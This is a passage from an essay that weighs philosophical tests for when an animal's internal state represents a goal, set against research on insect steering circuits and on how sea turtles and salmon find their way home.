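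Ward notes that theories of perception have the same problem, since a view of an object from one millimetre further away could count as a different stimulus. She sketches two replies. The first is that the purpose of an explanation determines how finely to divide behaviour. Researchers rarely care which junction released the chemical, so they would not normally count releases at different junctions as different behaviours. The drawback is that a state would represent something only relative to a purpose, and the motoneuron might count as representing something for a researcher who did care about the junctions.

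The other reply is that two behaviours differ only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. The answer then doesn't depend on the researcher, but someone would have to define "treats them differently". Ward admits that defining it may bring back the original problem or make the account circular.

It may help to ask whether the state prompts something different *because* conditions have changed. If some of a motoneuron's junctions were damaged, the rest might still make the muscle contract, but the cell would be firing just as it did before. A bee, by contrast, holds a different heading in a crosswind than in still air, and would end up in the wrong place if it didn't. The heart beats faster during exercise, but nerves and hormones set its rate, so they are better candidates for directive states than the contraction is.

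This way of dividing behaviour fits Ward's reasons for proposing the test, and it counts a fish that can only swim as having different ways of getting home, such as heading upstream of its target by different angles in different currents. Unfortunately, it also seems to let the Watt governor pass the test after all. The length of the linkage between the governor's arms and the valve is a more plausible candidate for a representation of the engine's target speed than the angle of the arms, because it helps to determine the speed at which the engine settles. With that length unchanged, the valve opens when the engine is too slow and closes when it is too fast, and either response would be wrong in the other situation. The dial of a thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler seems to pass for the same reason.

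Ward could reply that opening and closing the valve are only different amounts of one behaviour. But then a bee's headings might also be only different amounts of turning, and the dance would no longer pass the test. Ward could instead accept that the linkage represents a speed, but this would be awkward because the test is meant to exclude things that a simple causal explanation covers.

A third option is to treat this as a matter of degree. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes something like this for explanations that cite thoughts and wants. Such an explanation is out of place when the pattern it describes coincides with a single mechanism, and welcome when the pattern involves thousands of different mechanisms. In between, Bennett calls it "permissible but not very good". The governor has one mechanism, which an engineer can describe completely.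 No single mechanism takes a cook to the shop, the neighbour and the garden, and the bee presumably falls somewhere between. Treating it as a matter of degree seems the most reasonable answer, although it means giving up a sharp line between representations and triggers.

### Commands that leave no choice

Philosophers who study signals often say almost the opposite of Ward. On their view, the more tightly a signal determines what its receiver does, the more it is like a command. They work with signalling games, simple mathematical models of communication. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who cannot observe the state chooses an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the state.

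The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced these games in 1969, suggested looking at who has to deliberate. If the sender has to work out what should be done and the receiver only has to do it, the signal is imperative, like a command. If the sender only passes on what it has observed and the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is indicative, like a report. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies this to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When they hear the leopard call, the monkeys usually run up trees immediately, so we might take it as a command. When they hear the snake call, they stand on two legs, look around and then have to decide what to do, so that call is more like a report.

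Other philosophers have tried to avoid relying on deliberation. According to Chen's *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (2025), Kevin Zollman objected that a signal in Huttegger's model carries perfect information about both the state and the act. A command should carry perfect information about the act but not the state, and a report should do the reverse. Zollman's own model has one sender and two receivers, who have to do different things.

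Suppose Ann and Ben are clearing up after dinner. On odd dates Ann should wash and Ben should dry, and on even dates they should swap, but only a third person, the sender, has a calendar. On an odd date, the sender could tell both of them "odd", or tell Ann "wash" and Ben "dry". Someone who overheard "odd" without knowing whom the sender was addressing would learn the kind of date but nothing about what the person addressed would do. If they overheard "wash" instead, they would learn what that person would do but not the kind of date. If odd and even dates are equally likely, "odd" carries one bit of information about the date and none about the act, and the reverse is true of "wash".

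Some researchers apply such models to signals inside a single animal. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use a signalling game to argue that pain signals are mainly commands to the body. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) questions whether pain is linked closely enough to particular actions to support this view, and argues that theories of this kind cannot specify a command that is both necessary and sufficient for pain.

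Ward replies that these theories address a different question, which is whether a signal already assumed to be a representation is more like a command or a report. If a tight link with behaviour were enough to make something a command, the heart would be commanding the blood to circulate, since the blood circulates every time the heart contracts.

Ward also suggests that the tight link may be with an outcome, or with a behaviour described in general terms. This removes much of the disagreement. A leopard call reliably sends monkeys up trees, but they start from different places and climb different trees, so their movements differ. The call is tightly linked to being up a tree but only loosely to any particular way of climbing. This difference doesn't appear in simple signalling games, where an act is a single step that can't be carried out in different ways.

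The difference matters for the bee dance. Chen describes a game in which the receiver can see part of the world that the sender cannot. Part of the signal marks whether the receiver can act on the message alone or has to check that part of the world first. Chen treats a marker for acting on the message alone as imperative and a marker for checking first as indicative. A bee that follows a dance has to take account of the wind, which the dancer could not have reported in advance. If we treat each heading as a separate act, the dance would count as indicative. If the act is flying to the northern patch, the dance may settle what to do, and the wind affects only how to do it. Ward's test needs the second description because it is about a state that fixes an outcome and leaves the means open.

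### Disagreement with scientific usage

Ward accepts that many neuroscientists and psychologists would have to change how they talk. They often say that a brain area represents a goal or a command without showing that the area can bring about an outcome in different ways. One might object that a philosophical account should explain what scientists mean by "represent", and that an account has failed if it contradicts them this often.

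Ward answers that scientific usage is too unsettled to be a guide. Some neuroscientists complain that their colleagues talk about representation unnecessarily, and surveys have found that researchers are often unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something. Those surveys mainly concerned sensory states, so they are only indirect evidence about commands and goals, although Ward suspects that researchers are even less sure about these.

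This defence is fair up to a point, because a clear rule may be worth some disagreement with current practice if nobody agrees on when to use a word. But the surveys give no reason to prefer this rule to Shea's, which would let scientists keep more of what they say. The practical advice for someone reading a scientific paper is the same under either rule. The statement that some neurons "represent the goal" may mean only that their activity correlates with a certain movement, so the reader should check what happened when the animal needed a different movement to reach the same end.

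### Whether a fixed goal could be reset

Ward's definition of a specific contribution requires small changes to a state to produce small changes in the outcome, so changing the state would change where the animal ends up. This implies, though Ward does not discuss it, that even a goal that never changes in the animal's life must be one that something *could* change.

Suppose an animal was born on a coast that runs north and south, and finds its way back using a stored latitude. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so raising the stored value by a tenth of a degree should bring the animal ashore about 11 kilometres further north, whether it swims or flies. The stored latitude therefore makes a specific contribution to where the animal arrives.

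Suppose instead that a hormone makes the animal start its journey and inherited responses to currents and slopes guide it home. The hormone may lead to swimming in water and flying in air, so it produces one outcome through different behaviours. But changing the hormone's level would affect only when or whether the animal leaves, not which beach it goes to. On the definition as Ward states it, the hormone therefore does not represent the birthplace. She describes the navigator as an animal with a state that produces whatever behaviour is needed to get home, so it is unclear which of these animals she has in mind.

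The stricter reading of the requirement seems better than a looser one. Ward introduces the requirement to exclude states that help with many outcomes, such as those that control balance, so on a looser reading the hormone could pass if it contributes only to going home. But then any switch that started a flexible process would represent the result of that process, including the power switch of a homing torpedo that did nothing except find ships.

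If the state specifies a destination, changing it should make the animal head for a new place as flexibly as it headed for the old one, correcting for currents on the way. Showing that the state can be physically changed is not enough, because almost anything in a brain can be changed. An injury that altered the state and left the animal swimming in circles would change the outcome without showing that the state had specified a destination. An experimenter who can reset a suspected goal and redirect the animal has much better evidence than one who can only abolish the behaviour.

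The stricter reading brings Ward closer to Price, because both then link representing a goal to the possibility of having a different one. Price requires the goal to vary in the normal life of the system, whereas Ward requires only that it would vary if the state did. They still disagree about the animal with the stored latitude, but they could agree that the hormone in the other animal does not represent a goal.

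It also weakens one of Ward's objections to Price, that whether one state represents a goal should not depend on what other states could do. The mutant bees that can perform and follow only the dance for the northern patch are again an example. If somebody managed to produce a slightly altered dance and the bees would fly slightly further west after it, the dance still makes a specific contribution. If any altered dance would leave them at home, it does not, however well they correct for the wind. Whether the dance makes a specific contribution therefore depends on how the bees would respond to dances they never meet, which is similar to Price's interest in the dances that ordinary bees do meet.

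The choice between the two views depends partly on what we want to explain. Price's requirement suits the question of why a bee went to one patch and not another. If we ask instead how an animal reaches its only destination in all kinds of weather, it shouldn't matter that the destination has never changed. The second question matters most to someone looking for a represented goal in a homing animal, which is a reason to use Ward's test there.

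### Verdicts on six cases

The table below adds a feedback account, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it is corrected by signals about its current error or progress. This account does not require a representation of the goal, so a "yes" in the last column does not imply one.

Some feedback accounts do concern representation. Shea discusses the philosopher Imogen Dickie's proposal that a state has directive content only if the system can detect when its goal has been reached and then stops. Shea thinks this is too demanding for simple systems, because they would need one state for how things are, another for how they should be, and a way to compare them. He agrees that in a system that works by such a comparison, the state that sets the target can be purely directive.

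An asterisk marks a verdict that the philosopher does not give but that seems to follow from the test.

| Case | Does it represent a goal, for Price? | Does it represent a goal, for Ward? | Is the behaviour goal-directed, on a feedback account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat | No. The blood's movement always has the same function. | No. The heart can move the blood in only one way. | No. A single beat does not correct an error. |
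| The arms of a Watt governor | No.* They always serve to keep the engine's speed steady. | No. They can move the valve in only one way. The length of the linkage is a harder case.* | Yes. A change in the engine's speed leads to a correction. |
| A bacterium climbing a gradient | No,* if representing a goal requires working out which movement would serve it. | No.* The cell's chemical signal only delays the next tumble, and changing it would not set a new destination. | Probably. Changes in concentration affect each run, but the cell has no target level. |
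| The birthplace navigator | No. Its movements always serve the same goal. | Yes, if one state can bring it home by different behaviours. On the strict reading, changing that state must also change the destination.* | Yes, if it corrects its course on the way. |
| The bee dance | Yes. The flights serve to reach different places. | Yes. One dance can bring a bee to its patch by different flights. | Yes, if the bee corrects for the wind as it flies. |
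| A cook's intention to get an ingredient | Yes.* A trip to the shop could serve many different goals. | Yes. The cook could get the ingredient in several ways. | Yes. Finding the shop shut leads the cook to try elsewhere. |

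## Finding the goal signal in an insect's brain

Price's test and Ward's test both concern states inside the animal, so researchers eventually have to look there. They look for a goal signal, which is activity that they can interpret as setting the current target and that the brain can compare with the animal's current position or heading.

A good case for a goal signal takes several experiments. Researchers record from the suspected neurons while the animal steers, and check that the activity does not simply follow the direction the animal is facing. Then they alter the activity and see whether the animal steers in a different direction. Finally, they silence the neurons, or those that receive their output, and see what the animal can no longer do. This work is most advanced in the fruit fly *Drosophila*.

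### A compass and something to compare it with

The central complex is a group of structures in the middle of an insect's brain, and its layout is similar across species. In the fruit fly it contains neurons called EPG cells, which work as a compass. At any moment, one group of neighbouring cells is more active than the rest, and researchers call this patch of activity a bump. The bump moves from cell to cell as the fly turns, so its position indicates the fly's heading, the direction its body points relative to its surroundings.

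If a fly walking north goes round a pebble, its compass tracks the change in heading, but the fly also needs a signal that still indicates north to get back on course. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for that signal in another set of neurons, the FC2 cells, which spread across the fan-shaped body, part of the central complex.

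The researchers fixed each fly in place above a small ball floating on air, so that the fly turned the ball when it walked. A screen around the fly showed a bright vertical bar, which shifted when the fly turned, as the sun does for a walker who changes direction. Flies in this setup often walk straight for hundreds of body lengths, keeping the bar at one angle. The angle differs from fly to fly and seems arbitrary. The cells contained a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, so the researchers could watch the bumps through a microscope as the fly walked.

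### Separating the goal from the heading

The FC2 cells also had a bump that tended to move with the bar, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.88 for the compass. These correlations could not show which cells carried the goal, because a fly on course is facing its goal, so a signal for either heading or goal will correlate with both.

Every two minutes, the researchers suddenly moved the bar 90 degrees to one side and held it still for two seconds. To the fly, this was as if something had turned its body. Flies usually slowed down and then turned back to their old heading. While the bar was still, the compass bump moved by about 90 degrees, but on average the FC2 bump did not measurably move. FC2 bumps do move quickly at other times, so they were not too slow to follow the bar.

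The main comparison uses 14 jumps from 5 flies for the compass and 17 jumps from 7 flies for the FC2 cells. Mussells Pires and colleagues counted a jump only if it interrupted a straight walk and the fly later returned to within 30 degrees of its old heading. These criteria, together with requirements for recording quality and bar position, left 7 per cent of the jumps. Leaving out flies that do not turn back makes sense, since they may have changed their goal, but it could also have selected the jumps that suited the hypothesis. When the researchers dropped both behavioural requirements, they could use 59 per cent of the jumps, and the results were much the same.

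The experiment also illustrates an unsatisfied goal. For two seconds, the FC2 activity indicates one direction while the fly faces another, although nothing in the fly has malfunctioned. Turning does not correct the mismatch because the bar no longer moves in response.

### Moving the goal

Activity that stays constant while the heading changes might still have no effect on steering. To test this, the researchers gave FC2 cells a light-sensitive protein so that a laser could activate them. They aimed the laser at one of two places in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart. The full width covers all 360 degrees, so they expected each fly to switch between two headings roughly 180 degrees apart.

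In 16 flies, the headings for the two places differed by 166 degrees on average. Ten control flies, whose FC2 cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, did not switch in this way. The same place in the fan-shaped body produced different headings relative to the bar in different flies. The researchers expected this because each fly's compass aligns differently with the scene.

Flies took longer to reach the expected heading if they started further from it, and were slower or less likely to reach it if they were standing still when the laser came on. The laser therefore did not force a particular movement. The activity seems to set a direction, because a trigger for turning left would have sent the flies round in circles. The turn that follows depends on which way the fly is already facing.

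The experiment tested only two stimulated directions in each fly, and they were far apart. The recordings suggest that FC2 activity can indicate any direction, but moving the laser in small steps would test more directly whether the fly's heading also shifts by small amounts, as Ward requires.

### Turning two angles into a turn

The compass and the FC2 cells both connect to a third set of neurons, the PFL3 cells. There are 24 of them. Half send their output to the left side of the brain and promote left turns, and the other half do the same on the right. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of each cell, in spikes per second, as

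rate = f(cos(H − H₀) + 0.63 × cos(G − G₀))

where H is the fly's heading and G is its goal direction. H₀ and G₀ are the heading and the goal that give that particular cell its strongest input. The function f converts the total input, x, into a firing rate:

f(x) = 29.23 × ln(1 + e^(2.17 × (x − 0.7)))

The model cell's output stays close to zero when its input is low and then climbs steeply. The researchers fitted the model's parameters to recordings from PFL3 cells and took the cells' preferred angles from a map of the fly brain's wiring. The single-cell model explains 95 per cent of the variation in the averaged recordings, but only about 30 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in individual cells.

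Suppose the goal is north, at 0 degrees, and the fly is facing east, at 90 degrees. One pair of PFL3 cells has a preferred goal of 15 degrees. The left cell prefers a heading of 67.5 degrees, and the right cell prefers −67.5 degrees, which is equally far west of north.

- The left cell's input is cos(22.5°) + 0.63 × cos(15°), or 0.92 + 0.61 = 1.53. It fires at about 57 spikes per second.
- The right cell's input is cos(157.5°) + 0.63 × cos(15°), or −0.92 + 0.61, which is about −0.3. It fires at about 3 spikes per second.

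Doing the same for the other 11 pairs and adding up each side gives about 220 spikes per second on the left and 85 on the right. The left side is stronger, so the fly turns left, towards north. The table gives the totals for this case and three others.

| Goal | Heading | Left total | Right total | Steering signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 183 | 183 | None |
| North | East | 220 | 85 | Turn left |
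| South | East | 85 | 220 | Turn right |
| North | South | 126 | 126 | None |

In the second and third rows the fly faces the same way and sees the same scene, but it turns in opposite directions because its goal is different. These turns depend on the curve in f. If the firing rate rose in proportion to the input, the high and low inputs would cancel out across the 12 cells on each side, and the two totals would be equal for every heading.

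Experiments on the PFL3 cells support the model. When one side became more active than the other, the fly tended to turn towards the more active side about a tenth of a second later. Activating one side with a laser also made flies turn that way, while activating a similar-looking set of neurons with different connections did not.

In 8 per cent of trials, however, the fly did not turn towards the side that the laser had activated. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) suggests a possible reason by describing a neuron leading out of the brain that combines steering signals from the central complex with signals that depend on smell and temperature. A fly may therefore have a goal signal but turn another way because a smell has a stronger effect.

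### Facing the wrong way

The last row of the table shows a weakness in this kind of steering. A fly facing directly away from its goal gets no signal to turn. A slight movement to either side would unbalance the totals, so the fly would not face that way for long, but it might be slow to start turning.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, found that real flies turned at least as fast after a jump of 180 degrees as after one of 90 degrees. They attribute this to the PFL2 cells, a related set of neurons that send their output to both sides of the brain. In 33 flies, these cells were least active when the fly faced its goal and most active when it faced the opposite way. When the researchers activated them in 12 flies, the flies turned faster, but often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been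 walking forward stepped backwards. The PFL2 cells therefore seem to affect how hard the fly turns, while the PFL3 cells determine which way.

FC2 cells connect to the PFL2 cells as well, so one goal signal may control both the direction and the speed of a turn. A faster turn helps when the error is large, but a fly that always turned fast would overshoot, like the machine that swings from side to side as it steers towards a light.

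Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from the direction of its straight walks rather than recording the goal signal itself, and they leave open where the brain stores the goal. The flies corrected their course after only some jumps, and the voltage of their PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more in those jumps. This suggests that the brain can adjust how strongly the fly pursues a goal. A fly that ignores a jump may therefore still have a goal, but one that is having little effect at that moment.

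### Silencing the circuit

Mussells Pires and colleagues could silence only about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells. A fly that chose its own direction might have chosen one that its remaining cells could handle, so the researchers chose the directions themselves. They blew a stream of air on the fly for 30 seconds, and the fly turned to face it. Then the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180 degrees. Ordinary flies usually turned back to the direction the air had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested.

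In the main experiments, flies with silenced PFL3 cells managed between about half a direction and one and a third directions fewer than the control flies. This loss is small, but it is about what the model predicts when 7 to 17 cells are missing. One way of silencing the cells had a clear effect when the researchers repeated the experiment. Other genetic methods gave weaker results, some of which could easily have been due to chance.

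Flies with silenced compass cells still faced into the wind while it blew, but did not return to that direction after it stopped. They needed the compass to use a memory of where the wind had come from. Flies also learn to prefer other headings if an experimenter heats them whenever they face certain parts of a scene, and they need their compass cells to change these preferences.

There is good evidence that FC2 activity *can* set a fly's direction, but less evidence that a fly needs it to hold one, because the researchers did not silence the FC2 cells themselves. Other neurons might do the same job. The fly also may not store its goal in FC2 activity. The bump of activity sometimes drifted while the fly kept to the same course in the longer run, so the memory may lie in the strength of the connections to the FC2 cells, or in some chemical change within them.

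### Steering without a goal signal

In *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation*, Matheson, Lanz and colleagues (2022) argue that an animal that can sense the relevant cues all the time may reach food through a chain of reflexes, without an explicit representation of the goal. The flies that faced the wind without a compass support this point. An animal returning to a shelter it can no longer sense, however, has to store something about where the shelter is. Following a smell in the wind falls somewhere in between, because turbulent air breaks up the smell and the animal keeps losing it.

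Matheson and colleagues studied the h∆C cells, 20 neurons in the fan-shaped body that respond to wind from particular directions, mostly when the air also smells of vinegar. When they silenced these cells during a ten-second puff of vinegar, the flies turned upwind as usual but strayed from that direction towards the end. The effect was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that reflexes or other circuits can start the fly in the right direction and that these cells help it hold that direction.

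Activating about 15 per cent of the h∆C cells, chosen at random, made many flies turn and walk in a consistent direction, which differed from fly to fly. But the researchers found no relation between the cells they had activated and the direction the fly took. Because they could not choose the direction, this is weaker evidence of a goal signal than the FC2 experiment provides.

A fly might be able to walk straight without a goal signal. Mussells Pires and colleagues describe an imaginary fly with only two PFL3 cells, one on each side. It could only settle on the heading halfway between its two cells' preferred headings. A real fly has more cells, but *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) suggests that uneven connections among them might provide a "default goal" when nothing else does. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance*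 (2021) uses uneven connections of this kind to turn the compass signal into a steering command. So a long straight walk is poor evidence that a fly has a goal signal. The laser experiment is much better evidence, because the fly's default wiring presumably stayed the same when the laser moved.

### Giving butterflies a new goal

In the fly recordings, the heading changed while the goal stayed the same. In *Neural representation of goal direction in the monarch butterfly brain*, Beetz, Kraus and el Jundi (2023) changed each in turn. They recorded from the central complex of tethered monarch butterflies, which could turn freely as they flew and used a spot of green light in place of the sun.

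The researchers first moved the light. Of 113 neurons in 32 butterflies, 55 behaved like parts of a compass, and their preferred directions changed when the light moved. The other 58 did not change in this way. They might have carried the goal, or they might have been responding to something fixed in the room, such as the earth's magnetic field.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers gave 17 of the butterflies small electric shocks whenever they flew within 90 degrees of the direction they had chosen. The butterflies changed course by about 130 degrees on average. Twenty neurons changed their preferred directions when the goal changed but had not done so when the light moved, and another 13 did the reverse. The magnetic field was the same before and after the shocks, so it cannot explain the change in the 20 neurons.

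It is less clear that these neurons specify the goal. They fired most when the butterfly was flying directly away from it. PFL2 cells in flies do the same, and their firing depends on the heading as well as the goal. The butterfly neurons might therefore signal how far off course the animal is. Beetz and colleagues leave open whether these neurons are equivalent to FC2 cells. They also did not activate or silence the neurons to see whether the butterflies would change direction.

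The butterflies came from a population that does not migrate. Beetz and colleagues predict that similar neurons in migrating monarchs hold a southward direction in autumn and switch to a northward one before the return journey in spring. If so, a migrating butterfly would have a goal that changes only once or twice in its life, but would store it in the same way as a butterfly that changes direction every day.

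### How the fly does on the philosophical tests

The fly does well on Price's test. A left turn can serve to turn it north on one occasion and west on another, and the PFL3 cells combine the goal with the heading to select the turn that will work. This is close to the inference that Price requires. But an insect probably walks or flies straight in an arbitrary direction to disperse, and any direction may do equally well for that. Someone could then say that all these straight paths have the same function, just as they could say that all the bees' flights are for nectar.

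The fly also does well on Ward's test. The same FC2 activity can lead to a left turn, a right turn or straight walking, depending on the fly's heading, and moving the activity changes the fly's final heading. The same could be said of a ship's autopilot, and Westeinde and colleagues compare the fly's steering to a servomechanism. If representation is a matter of degree, the fly is some way beyond a thermostat, because memories of wind can set its direction, and the signal affects both how fast it walks and which way it turns. But a short equation describes much of what the signal does, so this is a fairly simple case of a represented goal.

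Recordings alone would not support even this conclusion. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) shows that the direction a goal neuron stands for depends on which steering neurons it connects to, and on which compass neurons those steering neurons connect to. In one simulation, Mitchell and Webb labelled the goal neurons with directions 180 degrees away from the ones the wiring gave them. The simulated insect made appropriate turns but followed its goal with a large, constant error. No one could have predicted where it would go from the activity of the goal neurons alone.

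Mitchell and Webb also found that a faulty circuit can appear to work. One circuit had compass neurons that covered only part of the circle, but it seemed to follow a wandering goal fairly well. When they moved the goal slowly through all directions, they found that the circuit could hold only two headings, at about 60 and 240 degrees. Anyone testing whether an animal can pursue a range of goals should therefore try them systematically.

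### From a heading to a place

This evidence is about a goal *heading*, which is different from a goal *place*. Two flies that started a metre apart with east as their goal heading would walk along parallel lines and never meet. If their goal were the same crumb of food, their paths would converge on it. Mussells Pires and colleagues suspect that the same steering circuit helps insects reach particular places, but their experiments tested only direction.

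Goulard, Heinze and Webb (2023), in *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, propose a model in which path integration tracks the insect's position, and the insect remembers its position and heading from the last time it was on course. Together these specify a place, and the model can calculate a new heading towards it as the insect moves. This makes the simulated insect better at approaching a target that it sees only now and then. The model can also store the positions of feeders for later trips.

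Much of this is still speculative. Goulard and colleagues assume that certain neurons in the fan-shaped body add up the distance travelled, but say there is no direct evidence for this. The steering itself needs few neurons. Mitchell and Webb built a working circuit from three compass neurons, three goal neurons and six steering neurons. They point out, though, that if the compass shifts relative to the world, the same activity in the goal neurons will send the insect in a different direction. This may not matter to an insect that only has to walk straight for a while, but one returning to a particular place must keep its compass aligned, and nobody yet knows how it does so.

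A similar circuit may guide an animal that has stopped to look round. Desert ants sometimes pause on a journey and turn on the spot, apparently to compare views. Freas and Wystrach (2026), in *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits*, reproduced these scans in a model that combines a steering circuit with one that makes the ant swing left and right, and that stops the ant's forward movement at random. The model predicted that turns towards the goal would be larger than turns away from it, especially when the ant faced well away from its goal. High-speed films of real ants showed the same pattern.

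In these simulations, the goal direction never changed. The circuit would have produced the same turns if something had reset the goal before each trip, so a researcher cannot tell from how an insect steers on a single journey whether its goal is fixed for life. That would require finding out what sets the goal signal and whether anything can change it.

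## Judging animals that return to their birthplace

Sea turtles and salmon are the nearest real equivalents of Price's imagined navigator. Many of them spend years at sea, then return to breed on the stretch of coast or in the river where they hatched. Researchers can't yet look for a goal signal in these animals as they have in flies. Lim, Goforth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles*, note that nobody has identified with certainty the receptors that any animal uses to sense the earth's magnetic field. Most of the evidence is therefore about where the animals go, and it is quite different for the journey out and the journey back.

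Both journeys seem to depend on two features of the earth's magnetic field: its intensity, or strength, and its inclination, the angle at which the field lines meet the earth's surface. Inclination ranges from 0 degrees at the magnetic equator to 90 degrees at the magnetic poles. According to *There and back again* (Lohmann and Lohmann, 2019), most places in an ocean basin have their own combination of intensity and inclination, which biologists call a magnetic signature.

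### Hatchlings on their first journey

Loggerhead turtles that hatch in Florida swim out to the Gulf Stream and spend several years in the North Atlantic gyre, a system of warm currents that circles the ocean, before they return to the American coast. Turtles that stray into water of the wrong temperature soon die.

In 2001 the biologist Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues at UNC-Chapel Hill tested whether magnetic fields help sea turtle hatchlings stay in the gyre. They took hatchlings that had never been in the sea and tethered them in a pool surrounded by electric coils. The coils could reproduce the magnetic field of a distant part of the ocean without changing anything else about the pool. *Regional Magnetic Fields as Navigational Markers for Sea Turtles* reports the results for three fields.

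| Where the field occurs | Average direction of swimming |
|---|---|
| Off northern Florida | East-southeast |
| Near the northeastern edge of the gyre | Roughly south |
| Near the southernmost part of the gyre | West-northwest |

Each direction would help a turtle stay in the gyre and move along its route. *Magnetic maps in animal navigation* (Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues, 2022) describes later work that extended the list to eight places. Hatchlings could distinguish two places at the same latitude, swimming southwest in a magnetic field matching one in the eastern Atlantic and northeast in a field matching one near Puerto Rico.

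A set of separate inherited responses could produce this behaviour. Off Florida, the local magnetic field makes the hatchling swim away from the coast and into the current, which carries it across the Atlantic. When it reaches the northeastern edge of the gyre, the field there makes it swim south, which keeps it from drifting out. Further round, another field makes it swim back towards America. None of these responses has to contain anything about the American coast or the other responses. The currents carry the turtle much of the way, and in computer simulations only one to three hours of directed swimming a day greatly improved its chance of staying in warm water.

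Natural selection can explain why the responses fit together, since turtles with unsuitable ones don't survive to breed. A response can also persist in animals that no longer make the journey it served. Lohmann and colleagues describe a landlocked population of salmon, descended from migratory Atlantic salmon, that still responds to the magnetic fields of the open ocean.

A turtle that always aimed for the middle of the gyre would also swim roughly east from Florida and roughly northwest from the southern edge, so the three headings do not prove that the responses are separate. But Fuxjager, Eastwood and Lohmann (2011), in *Orientation of hatchling loggerhead sea turtles to regional magnetic fields*, found that hatchlings took no consistent direction in a field from north of the gyre, where a turtle aiming for the middle should have swum south. Hatchlings also take no consistent direction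 in fields from several places on the route where drifting is safe. A single target could still explain these findings if hatchlings don't recognise the northern field and save their energy where they can. Separate responses explain both findings more simply, because selection would favour a response only in places where turtles often go and need one.

Neither Price's test nor Ward's supports saying that such a hatchling represents the end of its route. Its swimming always serves to keep it on the same route, so Price would not need a represented goal to explain it. Ward would require a single state that could bring the turtle to the end of the route by different behaviours, and the hatchling's list of separate responses contains no such state.

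The hatchling may represent only a direction. In the magnetic field from the northeastern edge, a hatchling has to turn left if it is facing west and right if it is facing east, so something in it has to specify south whichever way it is facing, as the FC2 cells do for a fly's heading. Mackiewicz, Glazener and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse*, review evidence that turtles recognise a field by one mechanism and keep a heading by another. Rapidly oscillating magnetic fields disrupted the orientation of hatchlings, but did not stop young turtles from telling one learned field from another. A hatchling could therefore represent the heading for each leg of its journey without representing where the journey ends.

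### Learning the smell of home

The return journey is different because the animal seems to have learned where to go. Biologists call this learning imprinting if it happens during a limited period, usually early in life, has lasting effects and is hard to change. *Evidence of Olfactory Imprinting at an Early Life Stage in Pink Salmon* (Bett, Hinch and colleagues, 2016) reports strong evidence that Pacific salmon imprint on the smell of their home water while their bodies are changing to prepare for the sea.

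*Imprinting to chemical cues* (1976) describes an experiment that changed what coho salmon learned. Researchers exposed young salmon to either morpholine or phenethyl alcohol for a month and a half, then released them in Lake Michigan. When the fish were ready to spawn 18 months later, the researchers added morpholine to one stream and phenethyl alcohol to another, and also monitored 17 other places. They caught most of the morpholine group in the morpholine stream and most of the other group in the phenethyl alcohol stream.

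This is close to the experiment that Ward's test requires, because changing what the fish had learned changed where they went. The stream smelled of morpholine only because somebody had put it there, so the salmon could hardly have inherited a preference for that stream. But the result is compatible with a very simple mechanism, in which a salmon swims upstream whenever it meets the smell it learned and searches when it loses it. The learned smell would then specify a target only in the way a thermostat's dial does.

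Smell also can't explain the whole journey, because chemicals from a river do not spread across a thousand kilometres of open sea. Haraldstad, Forseth and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical support for sequential imprinting during downstream migration in Atlantic salmon*, discuss the hypothesis that young salmon learn a series of cues on their way out and follow them in reverse order on their way back. They found some support for it in tagged wild salmon that had travelled downstream through a 2-kilometre hydropower tunnel. If the hypothesis is right, part of a salmon's return could be a chain of learned responses, each of which brings the fish to the next cue.

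### How one remembered value could guide an animal home

Lohmann and Lohmann argue that salmon and sea turtles also imprint on the magnetic field of their home area. The idea works well on a coast that runs north and south, where the field changes steadily from one end to the other.

Suppose a turtle hatches on a beach where the magnetic inclination is 57 degrees, on a coast where it increases by 1 degree for every 100 kilometres north. Years later she reaches the coast where the inclination is 58.5 degrees. This is 1.5 degrees more than the value she learned, so her beach is 150 kilometres to the south. If she had arrived where the inclination was 56 degrees, her beach would have been 100 kilometres to the north. She can return without calculating either distance by swimming south when the inclination is higher than the value she learned and north when it is lower, until the two match.

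Some turtles do behave roughly like this. In another experiment with coils, researchers caught young green turtles at their feeding grounds in Florida and exposed them to magnetic fields matching those about 340 kilometres north or south. The turtles swam south in the northern field and north in the southern one, as if returning to their feeding grounds. Luschi, Sözbilen and colleagues (2020), in *A biphasic navigational strategy in loggerhead sea turtles*, moved nine loggerheads from their nesting beach to places offshore. All nine returned to the area, but they first swam fairly straight in a direction that was not exactly towards home and then followed the coast.

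Biologists say that an animal has a "magnetic map" if it gets any information about its position from Earth's magnetic field. Lohmann and colleagues stress that an animal can have such a map without representing space in any particular way, or at all. A turtle may know that it is north of its destination without knowing by how much. The comparison in the example still requires a remembered value, and the turtle uses the same value to swim north on one occasion and south on another. If turtles find their beaches this way, the remembered value passes Ward's test, although the mechanism is hardly more complicated than a thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler.

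### Animals that follow a drifting field

The earth's magnetic field changes slowly, so the signature found at a beach or river mouth when an animal left may be somewhere else when it returns. Researchers can use this shift to test the idea without controlling what the animals learn.

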